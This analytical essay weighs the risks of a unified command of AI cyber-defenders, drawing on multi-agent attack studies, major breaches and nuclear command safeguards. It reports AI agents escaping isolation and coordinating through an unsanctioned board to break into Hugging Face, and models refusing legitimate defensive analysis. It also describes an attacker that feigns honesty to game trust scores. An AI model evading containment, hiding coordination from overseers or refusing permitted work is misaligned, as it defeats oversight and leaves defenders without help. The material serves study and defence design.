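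A hidden superior is a different problem, because subordinates cannot question the authority of someone they do not know is directing them. Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, compared teams with a visible leader, a hidden coordinator and no leader. The study covered 365 runs, each with five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 180 runs, an automated building system made increasingly coercive demands on the group, ending with a demand to choose someone to put out in the cold. In the other 185, the team reviewed a software specification. The hidden coordinator rewrote the discussion at set points, and the other agents received the result as an unsigned update to team policy.

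Fukui's main measure is a "dissociation" score, which rises when agents write more in a private monologue and use more protective language, and falls when they use more sexual language. Among teams with long ethical instructions, the score was about one standard deviation higher under a hidden coordinator than under a visible leader (0.98, interval 0.48 to 1.55). The hidden coordinators spent 44% of their actions on private monologue, compared with 11% for their subordinates.

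It is hard to say what this means for obedience. Keyword counts are a crude measure of what happens inside a model, and protective language counts as a sign of dissociation in the score even though the paper's title describes the loss of protective behaviour as a danger. The leaders never gave harmful orders, and Fukui did not measure how often agents gave in to the building system. In the specification review, every team given planted errors found at least one, so the test could not show whether hidden leadership made the work worse. The scoring was also generous, since it recorded at least one hit in all 60 reviews of a specification without planted errors.

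Fukui is the sole author and drew the main results from one model. Fukui preregistered the study after collecting the discussion data but before analysing any of it. The study's most relevant result for impersonation is minor. Fukui searched the subordinates' messages for words such as "hidden" and "manipulated" and found no sign that any of them suspected an author behind the policy updates.

### One stubborn agent

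Security studies in 2025 and 2026 found that subordinates can mislead a coordinator through the content they send it. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) compares the damage this does with the damage a corrupt coordinator does by misleading its subordinates.

They use the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists developed to describe how people in a group change their opinions. Each agent starts with an opinion, hears from its neighbours over several rounds and moves part of the way towards them. Once the opinions settle, each honest agent's position is

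final opinion = (1 − ψ) × its own first opinion + ψ × the weighted average of its neighbours' final opinions.

The number ψ, between 0 and 1, describes how easily others sway the agent. The attacker never changes its mind.

Suppose a coordinator has five subordinates, who talk only to it, and ψ is 0.5 for every honest agent. If the coordinator is the attacker, each subordinate ends up halfway between its own first opinion and the attacker's. The attacker's opinion then has an average weight of (1 + 5 × 0.5)/6, or 58%, across all six agents.

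Now suppose the attacker is a subordinate and the honest coordinator gives all five subordinates equal weight. The attacker's opinion makes up 12.5% of the coordinator's final opinion. The other four subordinates hear it only through the coordinator, so it makes up 6.25% of theirs. The attacker's weight in the team average is (1 + 0.125 + 4 × 0.0625)/6, or 23%. In a team with 100 subordinates, a corrupt coordinator would still have a weight of about 50%, but a corrupt subordinate would have just over 1%, unless it persuaded the coordinator to give its opinion extra weight.

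An honest coordinator dilutes a bad report, but a corrupt coordinator reaches every agent directly. The protection from an honest coordinator disappears when agents have no attachment to their own first opinions (ψ = 1), because a single stubborn agent then eventually converts the whole team from any position.

Abedini and colleagues compared the model with real teams of AI agents answering multiple-choice questions, some on common sense and some on choosing the right software tool. One agent in each team of six received a wrong answer and instructions to defend it. This agent argued for the wrong answer over ten rounds, whereas the corrupt defender in the perimeter game misreported positions. The researchers used questions that the team answered correctly without an attacker, and measured how often honest agents switched from the right answer to a wrong one.

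Across six AI models, the attacker succeeded 65% of the time as the coordinator, 33% when all six agents talked to each other, and 24% as a subordinate. The mathematical model predicted this order, and its predictions also closely matched how the agents' opinions changed. Vulnerability varied widely between AI models. In one set of tests, averaged over all three positions, the attacker succeeded 49% of the time against Ministral-3-14B and 9% against GPT-OSS-120B.

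Honest agents had little to rely on except their own reasoning when answering the questions. A coordinator in a real defence could check a claim against network records or ask another defender to look, but the experiment does not show how much that would help.

### Deciding whom to trust

A coordinator can also protect itself by giving less weight to unreliable subordinates. Abedini and colleagues tested this by having the system's owner ask the agents questions with known answers and attach a trust score to each agent's messages. This worked well against an attacker that always argued for wrong answers, cutting GPT-5 mini's error rate, for example, from 19% to 2%.

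The trust scores backfired when the attacker answered honestly until the owner had fixed their values. GPT-5 mini's error rate then rose to 83%, because the honest agents had instructions to follow the peers with the highest scores. Continued random spot checks lowered the rate to 35%, which was still worse than having no scores. A defender with a hidden loyalty could exploit trust scores in the same way. The scheme also depends on a central owner who knows some of the right answers and sets everyone's scores. An adversary who captured that owner could decide whom the team believed.

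### Central teams under several kinds of attack

The *TAMAS* benchmark compares a coordinator with two decentralised arrangements, one in which the agents take turns in a fixed order and one in which each agent chooses who goes next. The following success rates are averages of the ten models' published results for three kinds of attack.

| Source of the attack | Coordinator | Fixed turns | Agents choose who is next |
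|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions planted in material the agents read | 27% | 56% | 52% |
| One compromised agent | 44% | 47% | 47% |
| Two agents that contradict each other | 10% | 23% | 14% |

Coordinators did best in all three rows, though their advantage against a single compromised agent was tiny. Their clearest success was against planted instructions, possibly because a coordinator keeps returning to its own plan, while agents that take turns may follow whatever they have just read.

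In Kavathekar and colleagues' tests with a second software framework, central teams had higher safety scores than decentralised ones for six of the seven models, by between 0.2 and 11.6 points. The averages were close, at 37.09% for central teams and 35.98% for decentralised ones, because the seventh model, the small Llama-3.1-8B, scored far higher than the rest in both arrangements, and higher still without a coordinator.

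Kavathekar and colleagues nevertheless call the coordinator a single point of failure. Their main results do not separate attacks that compromise the coordinator from those that compromise a subordinate, so the gap between 65% and 24% in the stubborn-agent tests is better evidence for that claim. Together, the two studies suggest that a coordinator offers some protection while it is honest but does the most harm once it is corrupt.

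### What capable defenders would face

The agents in these experiments were ordinary AI models doing office work, browsing or answering quiz questions, and most of the harmful requests were plainly harmful. Orders to a defender AI would be harder to judge, because legitimate defence involves disconnecting machines, deleting software and locking people out of their accounts. An order to cut off a hospital's network might come from an adversary, or it might be the right response to an intruder. A defender would need evidence to tell the difference, and a captured command could supply false evidence along with the order. Engineers would also have to train defenders to do things that ordinary agents are right to refuse, which could make defenders less likely to refuse a corrupt order than the models that Hagag and colleagues tested.

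The attackers were also limited. Hagag and colleagues used fixed sets of requests, and the stubborn agent was no more capable than the agents it was trying to persuade. A hostile AI could study how the defenders respond and change its approach. The defenders also lacked protections that a serious command would have. Hagag and colleagues did not test separate monitors or agents that check each order against a policy, and none of the four studies tested signed orders or a rule requiring a second approval.

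These experiments also do a poor job of measuring how refusal can harm a defence. A defender that refused every alarming order would be useless during an attack. In a better test, researchers would capture the coordinator partway through a simulated defence, mix its false orders with urgent genuine ones, and count how many false orders the defenders obey and how many genuine ones they refuse.

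## What breaches of centralised security systems show

Nobody is publicly known to have built a unified command of AI defenders with many owners, so there are no known captures of one. The closest cases are breaches of security services that many organisations share. A bank may let one company certify its website, a second update its laptops and a third back up its email. Each supplier holds some authority that thousands of separate owners accept, and adversaries have used that authority several times. The software that receives a supplier's orders is much simpler than a defender AI and carries out any order that looks valid. These breaches are therefore a fair test of what happens when subordinates always obey, but they are poor evidence about what happens when subordinates can refuse.

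### Impersonation with a genuine signature

A browser decides whether a website is genuine by checking its certificate, a digital document signed by a company the browser trusts. In 2011 one of these companies was DigiNotar, a small Dutch firm. Browsers worldwide accepted its signature for any website, so whoever controlled its signing servers could pass off a fake site as the real one.

Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues investigated the DigiNotar breach for the Dutch government and reported their findings in *Black Tulip* (2012). An intruder entered DigiNotar's network on 17 June 2011, reached the signing servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. The intruder compromised all eight signing servers. The investigators found 531 false certificates and could not rule out more. Someone used one issued in Google's name to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people,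 nearly all in Iran.

DigiNotar noticed the breach on 19 July, a month after the first entry. It cancelled the false certificates it knew about and believed by the end of July that it had contained the problem, but it had missed the Google certificate. That certificate became public on 28 August, after Google's Chrome browser warned an Iranian user about it. Chrome carried a separate record of Google's real keys, and the certificate did not match. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, criticises DigiNotar for not telling its customers or the government immediately.

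DigiNotar had some of the protections that advocates of a well-guarded centre recommend. It kept its signing keys in special hardware in a physically secured room, and activating a key required a smartcard. But once a key was active, an intruder who controlled the server could use it. One card reportedly stayed in a vault throughout, which would have protected the keys it activated. DigiNotar also stored its logs on the servers that the intruder controlled, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues found signs of tampering. Since nobody could be sure which certificates were genuine, the rules of the system required DigiNotar to revoke everything the affected certificate authorities had issued, and the company went bankrupt.

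Twelve years later, a Chinese hacking group known as Storm-0558 was using a signing key stolen from Microsoft, a much larger company. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and had planned to retire it in March 2021, but postponed doing so. The group used the key to forge login tokens for Exchange Online, the email service that Microsoft runs for governments and businesses. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official American inquiry, explains that the key should not have worked there, but a second flaw allowed it to. With the key and this flaw, the group could open essentially any account in the service, anywhere in the world.

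Storm-0558 read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. It had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The scale of the breach depended more on what the spies wanted than on what the key could do. An adversary who didn't mind being noticed could have opened many more accounts before Microsoft cancelled the key.

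The State Department was the first to notice the intrusion. Its security staff had written their own alarm, which used a log that Microsoft provided only with a premium licence. The system had given false alarms before, and the activity that triggered it on 16 June 2023 could have been normal, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. Microsoft took until 26 June to discover that someone was signing passes with its key. Nine months later, it still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

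One attacker had to seize DigiNotar's servers, and the other Microsoft's key, before they could impersonate anyone. But neither locked out the real owner, who could still cancel the false credentials after learning of them.

### Corruption through a trusted update

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. Customers gave Orion wide access to their systems and accepted its updates. From March 2020, hackers hid malicious code in those updates, which SolarWinds signed and distributed as usual. The US government later identified the hackers as Russia's foreign intelligence service.

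Nearly 18,000 SolarWinds customers received a corrupted update, according to a 2022 review by the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of the US Congress. The hackers exploited far fewer of them; in February 2021 the White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The operation stayed hidden for about nine months, until the security firm FireEye, also a customer, investigated a theft of its hacking tools in December 2020.

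SolarWinds had signed the altered update itself, so customers who checked the signature found nothing wrong. Those who installed it promptly were exposed sooner than those who delayed. This complicates the case for unified command, because the fast distribution of repairs, one of its main claimed benefits, also helps an adversary who can alter a repair before it leaves the centre.

### Seizure of a management console

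On 11 March 2026 the hacking group Handala erased a large number of laptops and phones at Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment with 56,000 employees. It did this through the company's own management console, Microsoft Intune, which lets administrators update, lock or erase any enrolled device. Check Point Research links Handala to Iran, according to TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack*.

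Handala claimed to have wiped more than 200,000 of Stryker's devices. TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices* cites an unnamed source who put the number at almost 80,000. The source also said the group had taken over one administrator's account and used it to create another with wider powers. The devices carried out the group's commands as they would have carried out Stryker's.

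The console also reached devices that Stryker did not own. Tom's Hardware's *Iran hacking group claims attack on med-tech company Stryker* relays posts by employees who said the attack had erased their personal phones, which they had enrolled for work. Some could no longer log in to their accounts because they needed those phones as a second proof of identity. If this happened to the staff of a defence command, the people needed to retake it could be locked out just as its machines failed.

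Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) describe disruption to orders, manufacturing and shipping, and some hospitals had to reschedule operations that needed personalised implants. The company was fully operational again by 9 April, according to MassDevice. An analyst quoted by Healthcare Dive calculated that Stryker's first-quarter sales were about $317 million below analysts' expectations, though the company kept its forecast for the year.

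The damage was limited to the systems that the console controlled. Stryker's hospital communication services kept working because they ran on Amazon's and Google's clouds or on customers' own servers. Its defibrillators and connected beds also kept working because they operate independently of the company's network. Although Stryker had one owner and one security department, it had never put these systems under the same console.

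The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA (2026), responded by urging American organisations to require a second administrator's approval for drastic actions such as erasing devices. This quorum of two works only if a single administrator cannot create or control the second approver's account. If the unnamed source is right, Handala could create powerful accounts, so an approval rule without this safeguard might not have stopped it.

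An insider can attack a network without breaking in. *Messer North America engineer sentenced for New Jersey network sabotage* (Topping, 2026) describes an engineer who locked his company's administrators out of its network in 2023 and demanded $750,000. He received 32 months in prison. Court records describe plans to target thousands of computers.

### One credential for hundreds of owners

Stryker's console controlled the systems of one company. The October 2026 breach of ConnectWise, in which the attackers used AI, is closer to the capture of a command over many separate owners. ConnectWise sells software to firms that run computer systems for smaller businesses. Its Cloud Backup product keeps copies of clients' emails and files. To use it, each client gives the product broad permission to read and write data in its Microsoft 365 account. A single credential worked for every client that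 had given this permission, as Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026) explains.

Someone stole that credential. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the attack to Storm-0940, a group that CNA's *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says* describes as linked to China. ARTEX is a framework that lets AI models carry out the steps of an intrusion on their own. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026), the group tried to sign in to more than 2,250 client organisations, at 2,900 attempts a minute.

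The security firm Huntress confirmed break-ins at 162 organisations. It later found sign-in activity from the attackers' address at nearly 1,000, including successful sign-ins at over 300. The sweep that Huntress recorded began at 06:13 UTC on 15 October and lasted under two and a half hours. ConnectWise noticed something suspicious that day, and Huntress raised a public alarm on the 16th. ConnectWise shut off the backup service's access more than 44 hours after the sweep ended, at about 05:00 UTC on the 17th according to ITPro's *ConnectWise breach*.

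The shutdown prevented new connections but did not undo changes the attackers had already made inside clients' accounts. In one account, a captured ConnectWise backup application gave itself full administrative rights and then added new credentials to two other trusted programs, one of which belonged to Huntress, the security firm watching for intruders. Those credentials would have worked until 2028 and could have let the attackers impersonate Huntress. Huntress found and removed the credential. Clients also lost a defence while the service was off, because they could not restore data from their backups.

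Huntress saw a separate wave of attempts against 16 organisations in fields such as national security and trade. These failed because most of the targets did not use ConnectWise and so had never given it access, according to iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026).

### How long capture lasted, and who noticed

| Case | Authority that owners had pooled | Known victims | Time before discovery | Who noticed |
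|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Vouching for any website | About 300,000 users | 32 days for the breach; seven weeks from the first false certificate until the Google one became public | The company, then a user |
| Microsoft key, 2023 | Admission to email accounts | 22 organisations | Weeks | A customer |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Installing updates | Nearly 18,000 received the update; about 100 companies and nine agencies exploited | About nine months | A customer |
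| Stryker, 2026 | Erasing devices | One company and some employees | Entry date not given; the erasure was obvious within hours | Employees |
| ConnectWise, 2026 | Reading and changing clients' data | Over 300 organisations with successful sign-ins | About a day | The company and an outside security firm |

The captures that lasted longest were those in which the attacker stayed hidden, as spies have reason to do. An attacker who erases devices is noticed immediately, but may already have done the damage. A hostile AI could do both by secretly keeping control of a command until it had a use for it.

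People outside the centre raised several of the most important alarms. They could do so because they had their own logs and their own idea of what was normal. The State Department could raise its alarm only because it had bought a better log and written its own detection rule. A unified command that took over its members' monitoring to avoid duplication would remove this check.

Once a breach has been reported, a centre that can see everything is more useful than one that cannot. After the State Department called, Microsoft searched its service and identified the other 21 victims. ConnectWise could not see into its clients' accounts, so it could not tell which ones the attackers had entered, and each client had to check for itself. A centre could get this wider view by reading logs, without having the power to change anything.

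### CrowdStrike's faulty update

On 19 July 2024 a centralised defence caused widespread damage without an attack. CrowdStrike, an American security firm, sent a faulty configuration file to the protective software it runs on customers' Windows computers. The software works deep inside the operating system, so when it failed, the computer crashed and often could not restart properly. Microsoft estimated that the fault affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included machines at airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters.

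CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could no longer receive the corrected file, and technicians had to repair them by hand over the following days. As at ConnectWise, the centre could stop the harm from spreading much faster than it could reverse it.

The customers had separate owners, and many had chosen to delay new versions of the software until others had tried them. Those settings did not cover this kind of file, which went to everyone at once. CrowdStrike later promised to release such files in stages and to give customers more control over when they arrived. Releasing in stages takes longer, which matters when the file describes a new attack. A defence command would face the same trade-off each time it distributed a repair, and an adversary who captured it would prefer to send files to everyone at once.

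The 8.5 million machines had thousands of owners but one supplier, so a federation of CrowdStrike's customers would have suffered the same common-cause failure.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The events of July 2026 are evidence in favour of unified command, because the attackers worked together while the defenders were separated by company boundaries and by the rules of their own tools. Over a weekend that month, AI agents broke into part of the internal systems of Hugging Face, which runs a large public library of AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were. On 21 July, OpenAI said that the agents were its own and had been taking part in a test of hacking ability.

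For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack. According to the programmer Simon Willison's summary of the findings, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had found a way to communicate through an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

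Hundreds of the agents worked together, although nobody had put them under a common command. Scattered AIs can evidently coordinate on a large scale, though these all came from one developer and had closely related tasks. They also depended on a single board, built on a server for storing software, as their meeting place. If OpenAI's monitors had noticed the board early, closing it would probably have disrupted the group, at least until the agents found another.

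Hugging Face used AI of its own to detect the intrusion and do much of the analysis, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). But Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that when staff first asked leading commercial models to examine the attack, the models' safety rules blocked the work. A request to examine malicious code can look very similar to a request to plan an attack when a model has only the text to go on.

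The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines. They used it to reconstruct more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions within hours, which might otherwise have taken days, according to Milner and Weinberger in *AI defenders are fighting under rules their attackers don't have*. Both work for Echo, a security company, and have a commercial interest in the subject. They still make a useful point that the difference between defence and attack is often who gives the instruction, which system that person controls and what authority they have. Although the experiments on corrupt orders showed how dangerous it is when agents refuse too little, the Hugging Face case shows that a tool can also refuse its rightful user in an emergency.

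### Whether a shared command would have helped

A unified command could have helped most if it had monitored OpenAI's systems as well as Hugging Face's. It might then have connected the traffic leaving OpenAI with the intrusion at Hugging Face and stopped the agents where they were running. Hugging Face could only defend its own systems. But OpenAI already had authority over its agents and did not stop them in time, so it lacked adequate detection. A command would have needed better monitors inside OpenAI, and would have had to persuade or compel OpenAI to accept them.

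The five days between the two public accounts are a weaker argument for unified command. OpenAI needed some of that time to work out that its own agents were responsible. A direct channel between the two companies could have shortened the rest of the delay without giving either power over the other.

A command could also have arranged in advance for Hugging Face to use a model that would help, as could a contract with an AI company. Hugging Face could also have kept a suitable model ready itself, as it now recommends. Hugging Face's independence let it recover quickly. A command that required every member to use one approved AI, with the same safety rules, might have left all of them unable to investigate until the centre changed the rules. The command's AI might also have come from OpenAI, leaving the investigators to rely on a model related to the agents they were investigating.

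The attackers reached a limited set of internal data and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered its public models or datasets. The case therefore shows that separate ownership slowed the defenders, but not that the delay did much harm. Attackers intent on destruction might have made more use of the delay. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside test environments, so defenders elsewhere may need faster warnings of similar attacks.

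### Missing denominators

We cannot tell from famous breaches whether central security is more dangerous than local security. A breach at a company that serves thousands of others makes international news, but the hacking of one dentist's computer does not, and neither does a central service's success in blocking an attack on ten thousand dentists. The count of captured centres is also incomplete, because it includes only the captures that someone discovered. Tampered logs hid part of what happened at DigiNotar, and the spies behind the SolarWinds operation tried to avoid detection.

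Comparing centralised with self-managed security requires a breach rate for each. Suppose one centre serves 10,000 organisations, adversaries capture it once every 20 years on average, and each capture reaches a tenth of its customers. That averages 50 breached organisations a year, or 0.5%. If more than 0.5% of similar organisations that manage their own security suffer an equally serious breach each year, the centre has the lower average loss. Each capture would still breach 1,000 organisations at once, which matters more if they are all the hospitals in a region.

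None of the official reviews gives these rates, and no public dataset appears to compare losses under central and local security management among otherwise similar organisations. Insurers may be best placed to build one, because they see their customers' claims and security arrangements. They would have to account for differences between organisations that buy central services and those that don't, such as their size and how attractive they are to spies.

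Microsoft's email software allows a rough comparison, because Microsoft runs an online service and also sells Exchange Server, which customers run on their own machines. In early 2021 hackers exploited newly discovered flaws in Exchange Server, and the journalist Brian Krebs reported that they had broken into at least 30,000 organisations in the United States. The flaws did not affect the online service, where Microsoft's engineers install the repairs. In 2023 Storm-0558 used the stolen signing key to get into the online service and read the mail of 22 organisations.

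Counted this way, central management did far better. But the two groups of attackers had different aims, and Storm-0558 chose its 22 victims from a service in which it could have opened almost any account. The owners of the 2021 servers were also not independent in the way the formal models assumed, because they all ran the same flawed program. Each had to install the fix itself, so their losses are a good argument for a central body that repairs shared software quickly. They are weaker evidence against a federation whose members run different programs, and neither episode provides a breach rate for such a federation.

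## What military and nuclear command shows about guarding concentrated authority

Nuclear command gives better evidence than breaches of commercial services about how well a state could guard a command if it treated capture as a threat to its survival. It gives very few people control of a force that could destroy whole countries, and governments have spent about eighty years trying to stop anyone else from using that force.

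### Always and never

A government with nuclear weapons wants them to work every time the proper authority orders their use, and never at any other time. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of American nuclear command, calls the first aim positive control and the second negative control. Engineers could achieve the first alone by letting any officer fire a missile at the press of a button, or the second alone by keeping the missile in pieces. But measures that help with one aim tend to hurt the other, a problem that the political scientist Peter Feaver named the always/never dilemma.

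A command of defender AIs would have the same two aims. Its defenders should cut off a hostile AI as soon as the real command orders it, and ignore an impostor who tells them to cut off a hospital.

The United States has prepared to launch its missiles before incoming warheads can destroy them, which leaves the president little time to decide. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) warns that a president under this pressure might fail to respond to a real attack or might respond to a false warning.

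### What locks, pairs and delegation assume about people

A permissive action link is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that keeps it from working until someone enters the right code. In June 1962 President Kennedy decided to buy these locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held it, as the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) records. Officials worried that allied troops might misuse a weapon, that an "individual psychotic" might fire one, or that a commander might use one too early in a crisis, according to a National Security Archive account reposted in OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*. An official review from the same period had found American custody adequate but recommended steps against the seizure of weapons assigned to allies.

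A coded lock guards against unreliable people holding the weapon, but it works as intended only if the people with the code are reliable and survive long enough to send it. If an enemy destroys headquarters before it sends the code, loyal troops cannot use the weapon.

The two-person rule requires two people to act together to arm or launch a weapon, for example by turning keys that are too far apart for one person to turn at once. An article in War on the Rocks explains the rule by distinguishing authority, the right to give an order, from ability, the physical means to carry it out. A missile crew has the ability but not the authority, so dividing the ability between two people makes it harder for either to act without an order. The rule assumes that the two will not both act wrongly and that neither can force the other to take part.

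Two-person rules usually don't apply to the top leader. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019), such rules are common throughout the chain of command, but several nuclear states give one leader the legal authority to order a launch.

Delegating authority lets a military respond even if its leader is dead or out of reach. In 1957 President Eisenhower authorised senior commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if an attack came and they could not get a decision from the president in time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. Feaver and Geers write in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, a 2017 comparison of nuclear and cyber command, that up to seven commanders held some such authority between the Eisenhower and Ford presidencies. The government reportedly planned to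 withdraw at least part of this authority in 1976. It is not publicly known whether any of it remains.

Delegation conflicts with coded locks, because a commander who must be able to retaliate after Washington is destroyed needs everything required to give a valid order, including any codes. As Feaver and Geers point out, he can then make an unauthorised order look genuine to everyone below him. The arrangement therefore depends on his integrity. General Curtis LeMay, who led the American bomber force, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw Soviet planes massing for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground. That would have been a first strike, whereas Eisenhower had authorised retaliation.

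Instructions written in advance can also be wrong for the attack that occurs. One plan from the 1960s called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China in certain circumstances if the president was dead or missing. In October 1968 President Johnson's advisers recommended changing it so that commanders could respond to one country without attacking the other.

Arceneaux (2023) argues in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that nuclear use becomes more likely when, early in a crisis, leaders give lower commanders the ability to launch, even if neither side has crossed the other's red lines. An AI command that let every local defender act alone whenever it lost contact with the centre would have a similar weakness. An adversary could cut the connection and then feed the isolated defenders false reports.

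### Torges's three safeguards

Torges sorts the protections that nuclear states have developed into three types and proposes using them for military AI.

Integrity of command means that the force acts only on genuine orders. A missile crew checks the codes in a launch message against those already in its safe. An equivalent for defender AIs would be a signed order that also carries a serial number, an expiry time and a list of the defenders it applies to. A defender would reject an order if it had an invalid signature or a repeated serial number, had expired, or did not list that defender. These checks would stop forged and reused orders, but not orders from a corrupt commander or from an adversary who controls the signing machine, as the DigiNotar intruder did.

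Containment limits how much of the force one compromised node can reach, and avoids a flaw that all the nodes share. Each launch centre for America's Minuteman missiles is mainly responsible for ten of them, and normally a second centre must also send the launch command. One rogue crew therefore controls at most a small part of the force of about 400 missiles, and usually can't launch even that part alone. In a defence of 1,000 AIs, engineers could give each coordinator a key that works on only 50. An adversary who needed 600 defenders would then have to capture twelve coordinators. This limit doesn't work if a higher key can command all the coordinators at once. Without such a key, a genuine order to the whole defence needs twenty signatures, which take longer to arrange.

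Soundness of command is a check on the orders themselves, including those from the person at the top. It can require a second approval or let subordinates refuse orders on narrow grounds such as illegality. For example, defenders might disconnect a hospital only if an office outside the commander's control had also signed the order. Soundness of command is the only one of the three that would stop a legitimate commander from using the defence for a coup.

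### Who resists which safeguard

Torges claims that commanders have good reason to adopt integrity and containment, which protect their control, but often resist soundness, which limits it. The nuclear record fits this claim for presidents but not for the generals below them.

The historian Wellerstein (2019) writes in *NC3 Decision Making* that military commanders sometimes resisted the coded locks Kennedy ordered for nuclear weapons. They feared that an enemy would doubt whether locked weapons could be used in time. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, later said that the Air Force had set the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that the codes would never delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

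A lock on weapons assures a president that nobody else can use them, but it restricts a general who already holds them. Torges's claim therefore needs a small change: people at each level welcome safeguards against those below them but resist safeguards against themselves. If governments or companies joined a common AI defence, the central authority would probably want tight limits on members' keys, and the members would object.

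The record on soundness fits Torges better. American policy has given the president sole authority over nuclear use since 1948, and Hays still described the president as the sole authority in January 2026. Wellerstein finds similar concentration in nearly every nuclear state. In China, the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, holds this authority, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. Americans have proposed several ways to add a second approval, but none has become law.

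| Proposal | Whose approval the president would need | For which orders |
|---|---|---|
| Dellums, 1972 | Congress | First use |
| Stone, 1975 | A majority of a committee of about a dozen congressional leaders | First use |
| Markey and Lieu, 2017 | Congress, in a declaration of war that expressly allows the strike | First use |
| Betts and Waxman, 2017 | The attorney general, who would confirm that the order was lawful | Any use |
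| Gronlund, Wright and Fetter, 2018 | The next two people in the line of succession | Any use, unless they cannot be reached in time |

This does not prove that presidents blocked the checks to protect their own power. Congress did not pass the bills among these proposals, although they would have increased its influence. Wellerstein also lists three arguments for a single decision-maker: the need for speed, the danger that an enemy would try to paralyse the system by killing one of the approvers, and the belief that one responsible person should make such a decision. He does not find all of them convincing, but they could persuade a president who had no wish to misuse the weapons.

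Concentrated authority has also been a safeguard. On 10 August 1945, after the second atomic bombing of Japan, President Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his explicit approval. According to Wellerstein, presidents through at least the 1960s several times restrained military advisers who were more willing to use nuclear weapons. An advocate of unified AI command could reasonably argue that a single careful authority is safer than twenty owners who can each attack a suspected AI.

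Under Gronlund, Wright and Fetter's proposal, the president could decide without the other two officials' approval if neither could be reached within a reasonable time. With this fallback, an enemy could not prevent retaliation by killing the two officials. But someone who had captured the president's authority could remove the check by cutting the officials' telephone lines. An AI command would face the same trade-off. A hostile AI that can jam the command's network can trigger the fallback, so the fallback would have to allow only limited and reversible actions.

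### Relying on someone to refuse

Without a formal second vote, the remaining check on a reckless president is that someone might refuse to carry out the order. The secretary of defence may not be able to provide that check, as some people once expected. William Perry, who held the post in the 1990s, has said that the secretary is mainly an adviser and that a determined president could bypass him.

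At a Senate hearing in November 2017, a former head of Strategic Command, which runs America's nuclear forces, argued that officers could refuse an unlawful order. But the testimony suggested to Wellerstein that the military had no formal procedure for what to do if the president insisted. He also doubts that refusing unlawful orders would stop many rash ones, because the government already regards its nuclear war plans as lawful and the law of war leaves much to interpretation.

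In 1973, Major Harold Hering, who was training as a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force discharged him. Wellerstein writes that most people would agree a junior officer in a silo should not judge whether the president is sane, but that somebody should then say who does. He considers an informal veto perhaps the worst arrangement, because nobody knows in advance whether it will work.

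The same objection applies to an AI defender that is allowed to refuse unlawful orders. A commander planning a coup could give orders that each look lawful on their own, or get a compliant lawyer to approve them beforehand. A written rule such as "never disconnect a hospital without a second signature" would be easier to test than a general instruction to obey the law, though it would cover fewer cases.

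People have also stopped false reports from leading to orders. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system falsely reported an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, knew the system was new, doubted the alert and did not report it as genuine. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that he had time to doubt it, whereas an officer using a modern AI system might face dozens of high-confidence alerts at once. Petrov's case shows that a person can catch a machine's error, but not how often people would.

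### Armies divided against coups

Rulers have long used a form of containment against their own generals. James Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) describes how the governments of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria made themselves hard to overthrow. They gave sensitive posts to relatives and members of trusted groups, built a second armed force alongside the regular army, and set up several security agencies that watched the army and each other. The second force could be smaller than the army as long as it was loyal and strong enough to hold the capital against the few units that plotters could bring there.

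These measures make armies less effective in war. Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) compares how authoritarian governments promoted officers, trained troops, arranged command and shared information. A ruler who mainly fears a coup promotes loyal officers over able ones, restricts large exercises, makes commanders ask permission before they move, and discourages units from talking to each other. These practices make it harder to organise a conspiracy, but also harder for tanks, artillery and aircraft to fight together.

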